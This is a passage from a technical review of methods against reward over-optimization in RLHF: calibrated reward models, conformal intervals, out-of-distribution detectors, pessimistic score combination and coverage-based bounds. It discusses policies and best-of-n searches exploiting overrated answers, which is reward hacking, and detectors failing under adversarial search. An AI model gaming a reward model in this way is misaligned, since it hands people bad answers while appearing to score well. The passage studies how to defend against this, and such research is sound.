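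All four methods were similarly calibrated. In the two models that the paper examines closely, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters, the calibration error was below 0.1 and the error of the bounds was below 0.01. But for the ensemble of small networks on a general-purpose model, the error of the bounds rose sharply at 32 billion parameters. The Laplace head did best in most settings, but it did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons.

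The ranking itself favors confidence. If a model gets T comparisons right and F wrong, and is confident in T₁ of the right ones and F₁ of the wrong ones, its score is

T₁/(T + 0.2F) − F₁/(F + 0.2T)

Suppose two models each get 80 of 100 comparisons right. The first is confident in 40 of its correct answers and 5 of its 20 errors, and it scores 0.34. The second is confident in every answer and scores 0.40. A developer who wants to avoid false acceptances might well prefer the first model. *RewardUQ* does set limits on calibration error before using this score to choose training settings, which guards against some overconfident models.

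The starting model mattered more than the method. A Laplace head or a set of small networks can use only the frozen model's features. On general-purpose Qwen 3 models, both did worse than the adapters and the dropout method, which could adjust the features. Both improved greatly when they started from Skywork models, which are versions of Qwen 3 already trained as reward models. The Skywork models' features are more likely to separate good answers from bad ones, so a linear head can be both correct and confident more often.

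The Skywork models had also learned from about 26 million comparisons, roughly 400 times as many as UltraFeedback contains, so the experiment doesn't separate the benefit of better features from that of more preference data. Either way, a posterior over the last layer treats the features as fixed, so its variance doesn't include the chance that they are the wrong ones.

*RewardUQ* omits tests under optimization so that the quirks of PPO do not affect its assessment of the estimates. But calibration on existing pairs is an average, so good calibration can hide errors in the extreme cases that a search returns. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov found that accuracy on fixed stories was a poor guide to policy training, so *RewardUQ*'s rankings may not hold once a policy optimizes against the estimates.

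### Intervals calibrated on held-out ratings

Conformal prediction uses held-out data to set the width of the intervals. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models trained on numerical ratings. The model outputs several quantiles, such as the values that 10%, 20% and 30% of ratings for such an answer should fall below, and the median serves as the score. The training loss for the 90% quantile penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as much as one that is equally far too high, so the best estimate lies above 90% of the ratings.

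The quantiles divide the range of ratings into steps. For each held-out answer, Pan and colleagues find the smallest number m such that the narrowest block of m neighboring steps contains the actual rating. With 999 held-out answers and a target of 90%, they take the 900th smallest of these numbers. The interval for a new answer is its narrowest block of that many steps.

This interval has at least a 90% chance of containing the new answer's rating if the new answer and the held-out ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new answer's m is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. The proof doesn't require the quantiles to be correct. If the model is misspecified, it takes more steps to cover the held-out ratings, so the intervals widen. Neither Inverse Reward Design nor the Laplace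 approximation has this protection.

But the 90% is an average over all answers. Suppose that 90% of answers are short and 10% are long, and that the intervals contain the rating for 95% of the short answers but only 45% of the long ones. The average is still 90%, but if a policy learned to write only long answers, its intervals would miss the rating 55% of the time. A second theorem in the paper guarantees coverage for nearly every individual answer, but only in the limit of a very large held-out set. It also assumes that the held-out and new answers are independent draws from the same distribution, that the estimated quantiles approach the true ones, and that the ratings for each answer have a single peak.

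Optimization breaks exchangeability because it selects answers for their scores. Among 1,000 ordinary candidates, about 100 would have ratings outside their 90% intervals, perhaps 50 of them below. Best-of-n favors those 50 overrated answers, even if it ranks answers by the lower end of the interval. Reinforcement learning also changes the policy that generates the answers. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a severe distribution shift during policy training may make the intervals less reliable.

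Another limitation is that the interval's width mainly measures label noise, since quantiles describe how much ratings vary among similar answers. For an answer unlike any in the data, the network extrapolates the quantiles, and nothing forces them to be far apart. An interval can therefore be narrow because raters agreed about similar answers or because the network extrapolated narrowly.

Pan and colleagues tested the method on three sets of existing answers. In each test set, they kept the half with the narrowest intervals and measured how much of the variation in ratings the scores explained.

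| Dataset | Random half, ordinary model | Best earlier method | Quantile and conformal method |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 36% | 53% | 54% |
| UltraFeedback | 56% | 77% | 79% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 85% | 96% | 99% |

The gains over the best earlier method are small, and each method chose its own half of the answers, so the figures don't compare predictions on the same answers. The paper also proposes giving uncertain answers less influence on policy training, and its abstract claims that this reduces reward hacking. But its experiments test only predictions on existing answers, and it leaves broader tests of reinforcement learning to future work.

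## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Since prediction intervals can be too narrow for unfamiliar answers, a more direct approach is to measure how much an input differs from the training data, and to refuse it or lower its reward if the difference is too large. Out-of-distribution detectors do this by giving each input an unfamiliarity score. Developers choose a threshold for this score, often so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, and then judge the detector by how many unfamiliar inputs also pass.

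### Why a classifier stays confident far from its data

One candidate for the detector's score is the classifier's own confidence. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes a method that accepts inputs only if this confidence is above a threshold. A classifier with K categories computes a score f for each and converts the scores to confidences:

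confidence in category k = exp(f_k) / (exp(f_1) + … + exp(f_K))

For the threshold to work, confidence should fall toward 1/K as inputs become less like the training data. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence instead rises toward 100%. Each unit of a ReLU network replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive values unchanged. As long as the same units stay positive, the network's output is a linear function of its input. The space of inputs therefore divides into a finite number of regions, each with its own linear function.

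Almost any input, multiplied by larger and larger numbers, crosses a limited number of boundaries and then stays in one region. From there each score changes at a constant rate, so the gap between the fastest-growing score and the others increases without limit. If the scores for "cat" and "dog" at distance t are 3 + 0.1t and 2 + 0.2t, the two are equally likely at t = 10. Confidence in "dog" is 98% at t = 50 and 99.99% at t = 100, whatever the input looks like. Dividing all scores by 10, a common kind of correction for overconfidence, only delays 98% confidence from t = 50 to t = 410.

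Pixel values have a limited range, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to images. But Hein and colleagues multiplied images of random noise until ordinary networks classified them with 99.9% confidence, and the median factor needed was between 1.5 and 28, depending on the dataset. After they clipped the pixel values to the valid range, the networks were still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the images. The theorem doesn't cover transformers, which most language reward models use, because they aren't piecewise linear, but ordinary preference training doesn't teach them to give strange answers low scores either.

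Confidence does fall in a radial basis function network, which computes its scores from the distances between the input x and the training examples x_l:

f_k(x) = sum over l of a_kl · exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

When an input is far from every training example, all the scores are close to zero, so each of the K categories gets a confidence of about 1/K. This default for unfamiliar inputs is built into the formula. Developers could build a similar default into a reward model, but it would have to be a low score, because an unfamiliar answer with a score of zero could still beat familiar answers with negative scores.

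### Distance from familiar examples

Detectors based on distance usually work with the features z that a network computes, since raw pixels or words are a poor guide to similarity. A standard choice is the Mahalanobis distance from the average training features μ:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matrix of the training features, Σ, makes the distance depend on how the features normally vary together. Suppose length and number of reasoning steps, each scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, have a correlation of 0.9. A long answer with many steps, at (2, 2), has D² = 4.2. A long answer with very few steps, at (2, −2), has D² = 80, although its Euclidean distance from the average is the same. If the features are normally distributed, 95% of familiar answers have D² below 6.0, so a threshold of 6.0 accepts the first answer and rejects the second.

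The average can be a poor reference point. If half the training answers are computer programs and half are poems, μ lies between the two groups. There may be no training examples there, yet an answer at μ has a distance of zero. Measuring the distance to the k-th nearest training example avoids this problem. Developers can set the threshold for this distance the same way, from the distances of held-out familiar examples, but they have to store the training features and search them for every new answer.

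Zhang, Ton and colleagues' uncertainty estimate U is close to a Mahalanobis distance, but it measures from zero instead of the average. It therefore offers some evidence that distance in a reward model's features can track the gap between proxy and gold reward. Like the posterior variance, all these distances miss anything the features leave out.

### Estimated density

Another approach is to train a generative model to estimate the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, and to refuse x if

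log p(x) < c

where c is a threshold that most familiar inputs exceed. The idea goes back at least to 1994. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested it with Glow, a model that computes the density of an image exactly. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and then showed it photographs of house numbers.

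Glow assigned higher densities to the house numbers than to the CIFAR-10 photographs it was trained on. Density is usually reported in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.46 and house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image has 3,072 pixel values, so the total difference is about 3,300 bits. A density threshold that accepted most of the photographs would also accept most of the house numbers.

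The same thing happened with two other types of generative model and with several other pairs of datasets. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. However, a model trained on house numbers did give CIFAR-10 photographs lower densities, so the failure wasn't symmetric.

Nalisnick and colleagues explain that the house numbers "sit inside" the CIFAR-10 data. Both sets have about the same average pixel values, but the house numbers vary less around them. A normal distribution shows why less variation raises the density. With 3,072 independent values of mean 0 and variance 1, the density is highest where every value is zero, at about e^1536 times that of a typical sample. But samples almost never come near that point, because their distance from it is almost always close to 55. Density can therefore be highest at a point that looks nothing like the data. In the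 Glow experiments, images of a single constant color likewise had the highest density, at 0.59 bits per dimension, and fading real images toward gray raised their density.

*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) says the problem is most common when the unfamiliar data are simpler than the training data. A search that had to keep density high could therefore end in simple, useless inputs. For text, the probability of an answer can only fall as it gets longer, so a plain density threshold favors short answers. Nalisnick and colleagues note that generative models can detect unfamiliar inputs by using measures other than density or by training with examples of outliers. They also cite a comparison in which two kinds of generative model beat nearest-neighbor distance only when the researchers could tune them on known outliers.

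### Errors in predicting a reward model's features

*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) uses a detector that works without example outliers or a density estimate. Researchers in reinforcement learning have long rewarded agents for reaching situations where a small network makes large prediction errors, because large errors suggest the situation is new. Yu and colleagues use these errors as a penalty instead.

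They take the internal features T(x, y) that a frozen reward model computes at its tenth layer for prompt x and answer y. They then train a smaller network P to predict these features on ordinary answers. P should be accurate on similar answers and less accurate on unusual ones, so the score of an answer becomes

r(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²

where r is the original reward and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Best-of-n then picks the answer with the highest adjusted score. Developers who wanted a yes-or-no detector could set a threshold on the error, but the experiments used it only as a penalty. Computing it costs about as much as computing the reward.

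Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the 3-billion-parameter model that wrote the candidates, also wrote the ordinary answers. It answered up to 5,000 training problems from the grade-school math set GSM8K, and the answers needed no labels. "Familiar" in this experiment therefore means similar to what the policy normally writes for such problems. Yu and colleagues use these answers as a stand-in for the reward model's training data.

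They tested selection from up to n = 512 answers, or at most 5.2 nats, on new GSM8K problems and two harder sets. MATH-500 contains more advanced math, and BigBench-Hard contains reasoning tasks from other fields. All the problems have known answers, so accuracy serves as the true reward. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512.

| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
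|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline and raised the peak. Yu and colleagues say that accuracy kept improving with n, but their figures show a fall of 1.5 points. They also give the main penalty weight as 0.2 in one place and 0.8 in another. The main result almost certainly used 0.8, because in a separate comparison accuracy at n = 512 was 72.5% with a weight of 0.2 and 81.0% with a weight of 0.8. In that comparison, they label a weight of 1 as the penalty alone, which suggests that the weight sets the shares of reward and penalty in a mixture.

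The results depended on which features P had to predict. With the features of a randomly initialized network, a weight of 0.8 gave only 74.9% at n = 512. Improving P's predictions could also make detection worse. One version of P with about half the prediction error of a simpler version reached 80.2%, compared with 81.8% for the simpler one. Yu and colleagues argue that a very good predictor is also accurate on unfamiliar answers, so its errors no longer reveal them. The difference is small, but it shows that the method depends on P failing to generalize.

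### When familiarity alone does best

On BigBench-Hard, the best method was the penalty alone, which ignored the reward model and picked the answer whose features were easiest to predict. Its accuracy was still 22.1% with 512 candidates. The reward model's accuracy peaked at 17.3%, and the policy's accuracy without selection can't be much higher than that, because all three methods must return the same answer when there is only one candidate. Familiarity was therefore weak evidence of correctness, even though P had trained only on math problems.

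The reward model's highest scores were a sign that an answer was wrong. Picking from 512 answers by reward alone gave 1.7% accuracy, far worse than picking at random would have done if the policy's accuracy was anywhere near that peak. Adding this reward to the familiarity score cut accuracy in half. A penalty can stop the search from choosing the strangest answers, but it can't make a misleading reward useful for choosing among the rest. Developers would need some known correct answers to learn that they should drop the reward model, and the detector doesn't provide them.

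Selecting for familiarity alone also gains little from more candidates. Its accuracy on BigBench-Hard was slightly lower with 512 candidates than at its peak. The method resists overoptimization partly because it selects for a typical answer rather than a good one, and it would fail wherever the policy's typical answer is wrong.

Some of the benefit may come from enforcing the answer format. The GSM8K instructions asked for the final number after a special marker, and Yu and colleagues say the penalty filters out answers that break this rule. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long answer without the marker first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th. That answer also contained a reasoning error, but a correct answer in an unusual format could receive the same penalty.

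### Staying within supported words

The caution penalty applies to a whole answer. Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, check each token, a word or piece of a word, as the policy writes it. They keep the part of the reward model that predicts the next token and train it on the answers in the preference data. It then estimates β(a|s), the probability that token a would follow the text s in those data. A token counts as supported if

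β(a|s) > 0.0001

To test whether this identifies answers that the reward model scores unreliably, they collected answers written during ordinary PPO training and paired each with an answer from the starting policy. When the PPO answers contained only supported tokens, the reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs. When they contained unsupported tokens, agreement fell to 58.1%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. In two more runs, agreement fell from 71.6% to 62.3% and from 74.8% to 59.0%.

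PPO uses a second network, the value model, to estimate how much reward a partly written answer will earn. Dai and colleagues train it to predict −15 after an unsupported token, which is meant to be lower than any ordinary value. After a supported token, the training target keeps its usual form, whereas a KL penalty also discourages moves toward answers that the preference data cover well. Dai and colleagues prove that an idealized version of their method keeps improving until it reaches the policy with the highest proxy reward among those that use only supported tokens. The proof does not rule out errors in the proxy reward on supported answers.

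The experiments trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models with 774 million to 2.7 billion parameters and measured the result with an 8-billion-parameter gold model. Under the new method, gold reward rose throughout training with all three sizes of reward model, while most of the alternatives, including ensembles of four reward models, showed overoptimization. Unsupported tokens became much more common as overoptimization set in under ordinary training but stayed rare under the new method. Because the new method penalizes these tokens directly, their rarity is weaker evidence that it works than the rise in gold reward.

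Dai and colleagues also trained a reward model on the original preference data and used GPT-4o as the judge. Their policy beat the starting policy in 57.5% of comparisons after 79 steps and 61.5% after 158. Over the same period, the win rate fell from 50.8% to 46.8% for ordinary PPO and from 53.2% to 51.8% for training on the lowest score in an ensemble. The run was too short to show whether the gains would last under much longer optimization.

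Judging support one token at a time can be both too lenient and too strict. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.001, passes the test even though its total probability is 10⁻³⁰⁰. A single rare name can cause a good answer to be classified as unsupported. If one token in 1,000 falls below the threshold by chance, about 39% of 500-token answers contain at least one such token. Dai and colleagues also point out that an unfamiliar prompt may have no supported answer at all.

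### When a search includes the detector

A detector's error rate on ordinary unfamiliar inputs is a poor guide to how well it will work in a search. Suppose a detector wrongly passes 1% of bad, unfamiliar answers, independently of their reward. If 1,000 such answers have very high rewards, about ten get through, and best-of-n returns one of the ten. The search needs about 100 times as many candidates to find a bad answer as without the detector, which adds log 100, or about 4.6 nats. If the search can also select for the detector's mistakes, the protection may be much weaker.

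Hein and colleagues tested this on image classifiers in 2018. They first trained the network to spread its confidence evenly over the categories when shown noise images. In another version, they changed each noise image slightly to raise the network's confidence as much as possible, then trained on the result. The table shows average confidence for networks trained on the ten CIFAR-10 categories, where 10% is the lowest possible value. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of other kinds of objects.

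| Training | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Noise | Noise chosen to raise confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 80.0% | 76.4% | 82.5% | 100% |
| With noise | 94.6% | 32.7% | 76.1% | 10.0% | 98.5% |
| With chosen noise | 94.8% | 26.3% | 76.4% | 10.0% | 11.2% |

The network trained on plain noise looked perfect on new noise but failed almost completely on images chosen by a search. Training on noise chosen by a search fixed this, even when the test search was longer than the one used in training. But neither method helped with CIFAR-100. At a threshold that accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, the best network accepted 71% of CIFAR-100 images. It also accepted 59% of CIFAR-10 images that Hein and colleagues had altered slightly to mislead it. Multiplying noise by a large enough number still produced 99.9% confidence, though the median factor needed rose from 8 to 45.

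The recent language experiments also optimize against the detector, though less aggressively. Yu and colleagues' best-of-n maximizes a score that includes the penalty, so it would favor a bad answer that P happened to predict well. Dai and colleagues' policy could likewise learn bad answers made entirely of supported tokens. Accuracy and gold reward held up fairly well in both cases, which is better evidence than a test on fixed examples. But neither experiment trained an attacker to find bad answers that the detector accepts, as Bukharin and colleagues did for reward models. The language detectors have therefore held up against best-of-n with up to 512 candidates and against ordinary policy training, but they haven't been given the kind of test that the network trained on plain noise failed.

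### Unfamiliar is not the same as bad

A good detector catches a page of gibberish because it is unfamiliar, but it may give the same score to a correct proof whose method no training answer used. A fluent solution with a mistake in the fourth line passes because it looks familiar. Lowering the amount of unfamiliarity that the detector allows will stop more gibberish, but it will also reject more unusual proofs and do little about mistakes in fluent solutions.

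Errors on familiar-looking inputs were common in these experiments. On GSM8K, Yu and colleagues' method still picked a wrong answer 19% of the time with the penalty and 512 candidates. In Dai and colleagues' main run, the reward model disagreed with the gold model on 24% of pairs even when every token had support. The experiments provide less evidence about good answers that the detectors rejected, because accuracy and gold reward measure only the answers that a system produces.

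Yu and colleagues' theorem rules out both problems by assumption. It represents each answer as a list of normally distributed features, some familiar to the reward model and some not. It assumes that the reward model is exactly right about the familiar features and that the unfamiliar ones don't affect true quality. An answer therefore can't be good because of something new, and the reward model can't overrate it for a familiar reason. Under these assumptions, best-of-n with the penalty gets close to the best possible choice as n grows. But ordinary best-of-n also keeps improving, only more slowly, so the theorem doesn't describe the drops in accuracy that the penalty reduced in the experiments.

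## Turning uncertainty into a lower score

An ensemble, a posterior or a detector can show developers that a score is uncertain, but best-of-n and PPO still require one number for each answer. Suppose K reward models, or K samples from a posterior, score an answer, and the scores have mean μ and variance σ². Four rules for combining these scores are common.

| Rule | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Mean | μ |
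| Minimum | The lowest of the K scores |
| Variance penalty | μ − λσ² |
| Low quantile | The score that a chosen share of the K scores, such as 10%, fall below |

Taking the mean cancels some errors but deducts nothing for uncertainty. Eisenstein and colleagues also tried the median and μ − σ, and found the minimum worse than the alternatives. Subtracting λσ is more practical than subtracting λσ² because λ doesn't need retuning when the scores are rescaled. If every score doubles, μ and σ double but σ² quadruples, so the old λ makes the σ² penalty too large.

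### One formula behind three of the rules

Hahami and colleagues show that the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty all come from one formula:

r̃ = −β · log(average of exp(−r/β))

To derive it, imagine an adversary who wants the answer's average reward to be as low as possible. The adversary can replace the distribution p of possible rewards with another distribution Q, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between them. The answer's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

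r̃ = minimum over Q of [average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p)]

Let Z be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q\*(r) = p(r) · exp(−r/β)/Z, which is p reweighted toward low rewards. Substituting Q\* into the definition of KL divergence gives

average of r under Q + β · KL(Q ‖ p) = β · KL(Q ‖ Q\*) − β · log Z

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero when the two distributions are the same. The adversary therefore does best by choosing Q\*, and the score is −β · log Z.

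When β is very large, moving away from p costs too much, so the score approaches the mean. When β is close to zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest score, which gives the minimum. If p is a normal distribution, the formula becomes exactly

r̃ = μ − σ²/2β

which is the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β). For other distributions, these are only the first two terms of a series, and the next term depends on skewness. Low quantiles don't come from the formula. Hahami and colleagues suggest quantile-based rules for heavy-tailed distributions, where one very low score can dominate the average of exp(−r/β).

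The case for lowering an uncertain score is that a search selects answers whose scores are too high. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify it. Hahami and colleagues also derive a version without an adversary, in which exp(r/β) is the probability that an answer is acceptable. Averaging that probability over the possible rewards gives a score of β · log(average of exp(r/β)), which is never below the mean reward, so uncertainty raises the score.

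Hahami and colleagues give β the same value as the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, which leaves no λ to tune. They acknowledge that the two have different roles and need not be equal. Using the same value can make the rule very strict. The lowest score contributes at least exp(−minimum/β)/K to the average, so

minimum ≤ r̃ ≤ minimum + β · log K

With five reward models and β = 0.1, the formula gives a result at most 0.16 above the lowest score. Coste and colleagues used KL weights of 0.01 and 0.2. At such values, the formula differs little from the minimum unless the scores are close together.

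### Eight high scores and two low ones

Suppose eight of ten reward models score a suspect answer 3 and the other two score it −3. All ten score a familiar answer 1. The familiar answer gets 1 under every rule, while the suspect answer's score depends on β.

| β | Formula | Variance penalty, λ = 1/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | 1.80 | 1.80 |
| 10 | 1.48 | 1.51 |
| 1 | −1.40 | −1.08 |
| 0.5 | −2.20 | −3.96 |
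| Near 0 | −3.00 | No lower limit |

The suspect answer has the higher mean, but the formula scores the familiar answer higher when β is below about 4.5. At β = 1, the variance penalty lowers the suspect answer's score too little because it ignores the skew toward low scores. At β = 0.5, it gives that answer −3.96, which is lower than any of the ten models' scores. A system using it would prefer an answer that all ten models score −3.5, although every model scores the suspect answer higher.

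A low quantile can change abruptly with the chosen level. The 10% quantile of the suspect answer's scores is −3 and the 30% quantile is 3, so the choice of level decides the outcome. Conditional value at risk, which here averages the lowest 30% of the scores, gives −1.

Real ensembles are usually smaller. If each reward model had a 20% chance of scoring the suspect answer −3, an ensemble of five would contain no low scores 33% of the time, and every rule would return 3. Even when low scores are present, five models give a poor estimate of the variance, with a typical error of about 71% for normally distributed scores. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance penalty for small ensembles, because estimating skew and other details of the distribution takes even more scores.

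If all ten models wrongly score the suspect answer 3, the mean, the minimum and the quantiles are all 3, and the formula also gives 3 for any β. No rule for combining the scores would have removed the shared preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

### What a score of zero means

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only differences between scores, so each reward model can end up with its own constant added to all its scores for a prompt. This is harmless with a single reward model, because the constant changes neither which answer scores highest nor the best policy under a KL penalty.

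But Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the constants can make the minimum and the median meaningless when there are several reward models. If one model scores every response to a prompt 10 points lower than the others do, the minimum will usually be that model's score, and the other models will have no influence.

The constants also distort a variance penalty. Suppose two models' scores for a prompt differ by a constant 10 points, and the models also disagree by 1 point about one answer. The gap between their scores is then 11 or 9, depending on whether the disagreement adds to the constant or offsets it, and the variance is 30.25 or 20.25. Without the constant, the variance would be 0.25 in both cases. The constants don't affect how the mean ranks answers to a prompt, because they shift every answer's mean by the same amount.

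Eisenstein and colleagues' remedy is to add a small penalty to the training loss:

η · (r(x, a) + r(x, b))²

This pushes the two scores in each pair to add up to zero. The comparisons still determine the difference between the scores, so the models' constants agree, at least for prompts like those in the data. But a score of zero then means "average for the answers in this pair", so an answer with serious errors can score zero if the other answer has serious errors too.

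A rule that treats answers as not good until shown otherwise needs a zero with a fixed meaning. Developers could choose a safe default response y₀ for each prompt, such as passing the question to a person, and compute each reward model's margin over it:

mᵢ(x, y) = rᵢ(x, y) − rᵢ(x, y₀)

Subtracting the default's score from the answer's score cancels each model's constant. A margin of 0 means the model predicts an even chance that raters prefer the answer to the default, and a margin of 3 means a 95% chance. Developers would then combine the margins with one of the rules above and accept an answer only if the result is positive. They have to subtract before combining because otherwise the constants still determine which model supplies the minimum.

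In the example with ten models, suppose every model gives the default a score of 0. At β = 1, the formula rejects the suspect answer and accepts the familiar one. If every model instead gives the default a score of 2, the formula rejects both answers and the system should return the default.

This works only if the raters have compared the default with other answers. If they haven't, the reward models may disagree about the default, which makes every margin uncertain. Labels for single answers, such as whether a summary contains a false claim, can also set the zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues note that reward models trained on such labels don't have an arbitrary constant.

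### Why a low estimate can survive a long search

Let R(y) be the true reward of a candidate y, and let L(y) be an estimate that never exceeds it. Choose the candidate ŷ with the highest L. Then for any rival y′,

R(ŷ) ≥ L(ŷ) ≥ L(y′)

The left inequality holds because L never exceeds R, and the right one holds because ŷ has the highest L. The chosen answer's true reward is therefore at least as high as every candidate's low estimate, however many candidates the system searches. If one candidate has a true reward of 5 and a low estimate of 3, the chosen answer's true reward is at least 3. If the candidates include a default whose reward is known exactly, the chosen answer is never worse than the default.

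The loss from choosing ŷ instead of y′ is at most R(y′) − L(y′), the amount by which the method underrates y′. Overrating, the cause of the optimizer's curse, can't occur. An estimate of minus a million for every answer would also satisfy the condition but give no reason to choose one answer over another. Yu and colleagues therefore want their penalized score to stay below the true reward, and to be close to it for good answers.

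The difficulty is that the low estimate must hold for every candidate. The tightest-fit rule gave this kind of certainty for categories, provided the true concept was among the hypotheses, but estimates for reward models are usually right only with some probability. Suppose L exceeds the true reward for 1 candidate in 10,000. If a system draws 12,500 independent candidates, the largest number in Coste and colleagues' experiments, the chance of at least one failure is

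1 − (1 − 0.0001)^12,500 ≈ 71%

One failure changes the result only if the affected answer also has the highest L. But choosing the highest L favors answers whose L is too high.

The failure rate would have to be about 1 in 250,000 to bring the chance of any failure down to 5%. The amount developers would have to subtract to reach that rate depends on how the errors are distributed. If the errors are normal, it is about 4.5 standard deviations instead of 3.7. If the chance of an error above t is 1/t², it is 500 points instead of 100.

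As with conformal intervals, a failure rate measured before reinforcement learning may no longer apply once training changes the policy.

### How far accuracy on ordinary answers carries

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, relate the possible loss to coverage, which measures how well the starting system's answers represent those of a better policy. For a policy π and a starting system π₀, it is

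C(π) = average of π(y)/π₀(y) over answers y drawn from π

If the starting system solves a problem 5% of the time and π gives only those correct answers, in the same proportions, then every ratio is 20, so C(π) = 20.

Let e(y) be the reward model's error on answer y, and let ε be the root-mean-square error on the starting system's answers. The average size of the error under π equals the average of (π/π₀) · |e| under π₀. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most

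√(average of (π/π₀)² under π₀) · √(average of e² under π₀) = ε · √C(π)

With ε = 0.1 and a coverage of 20, the average error under π can be as large as 0.45.

More computing can't remove this limit. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method, however many answers it draws, and any coverage C of at least 16 that the starting system allows, there is a problem on which the method falls at least ε√C/4 short of a policy with coverage of at most C.

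Best-of-n has a further problem. For rewards between 0 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues' bound on its shortfall is

C/n + ε√n

The first term falls with n because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a rare, badly overrated answer, and rare errors can be large without affecting ε much. If a reward model overrates answers with a total probability of 1/n by ε√n and is exactly right about all others, its root-mean-square error is only ε. A sample of n answers then has about a 63% chance of including an overrated answer. With ε = 0.01, the second term reaches 1, the full range of the reward, at n = 10,000.

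Even with the best n, the bound shrinks only as ε^(2/3). If ε is 0.001, ε^(2/3) is 0.01, ten times as large. Huang and colleagues show that for some problems best-of-n can't do better than this. It does much better if π/π₀ is small for every answer and not just on average, as in the example where every ratio is 20.

Their alternative replaces the KL penalty with a chi-squared penalty. They define the chi-squared divergence as (C(π) − 1)/2, so the penalty limits coverage directly. The best policy under this penalty is

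π(y) = π₀(y) · max(0, (r(y) − c)/β)

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, no answer can become more than 11 times as likely as it was under the starting system. With a KL penalty of the same weight, the increase can be as large as 22,000 times. For the best β, the shortfall is at most a constant times ε√C, which matches the limit for all methods, and the guarantee doesn't weaken as n grows. But finding that β requires knowing both ε and C.

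Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and sampled up to 8,192 answers per question. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to the starting system, first for the chi-squared method and then for best-of-n.

| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU math and chemistry | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST, 1.4 billion parameters | 0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | 3.4 / 3.3 |
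| Gemma-RM, 2 billion | 5.6 / 4.1 | 14.3 / 7.6 | 18.4 / 15.4 |
| Llama-RM, 3 billion | 12.0 / 12.1 | 24.5 / 25.4 | 41.5 / 41.7 |
| ARMO-RM, 7 billion | 12.4 / 13.1 | 21.1 / 16.2 | 26.7 / 21.7 |

Only the difference for OASST on GSM8K is clearly larger than the margins of error. The comparison also favors the chi-squared method, since Huang and colleagues picked its best β but fixed n for best-of-n. They suspect the differences are small because every answer in these tests is either right or wrong, the case where their theory predicts best-of-n will do well.

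The penalty depends on how far the whole policy has moved and does not account for which unfamiliar answers the reward model is likely to overrate. Yu and colleagues consider it overly conservative for this reason. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) likewise found in *Best-of-Tails* that the chi-squared method avoided the decline seen with best-of-n but stopped improving early.

Hsu and colleagues choose the penalty separately for each prompt. When many candidates score near the maximum, their method behaves like the chi-squared one. When high scores are rare, it behaves more like a KL penalty, which favors the top scorers much more strongly. In tests with up to 1,024 candidates, it reached higher true rewards than the chi-squared method and didn't decline as best-of-n did. The distribution of high scores varied widely across 500 prompts, so a single setting for all of them is unlikely to be best.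 But the method uses only the reward model's scores, so it can't distinguish a rare excellent answer from an overrated one.

### Collecting labels where the optimized system will go

Poor coverage can also be a reason to collect different labels. In Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, the question is which outputs experts should label before developers correct a reward model and optimize against it. With β as the weight of the KL penalty, their bound on the shortfall is

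(1/2β) · (coverage factor) · (variance of the remaining error)

The shortfall here includes the KL penalty. The coverage factor is large if the optimized policy might produce outputs that the labeled sample was very unlikely to contain. The bound uses the variance of the error because adding the same amount to every score doesn't change which policy is optimal.

A simple example from the paper shows how a score can look accurate and still be unsafe to optimize. There is one good output with a true reward of 0 and many bad ones with a true reward of −1. The reward model scores the good output 0 and the bad ones 1. If the starting system produces a bad output once in 1,000 times, the reward model's mean squared error is 0.004. But after optimization with β = 0.1, about 96% of the outputs are bad.

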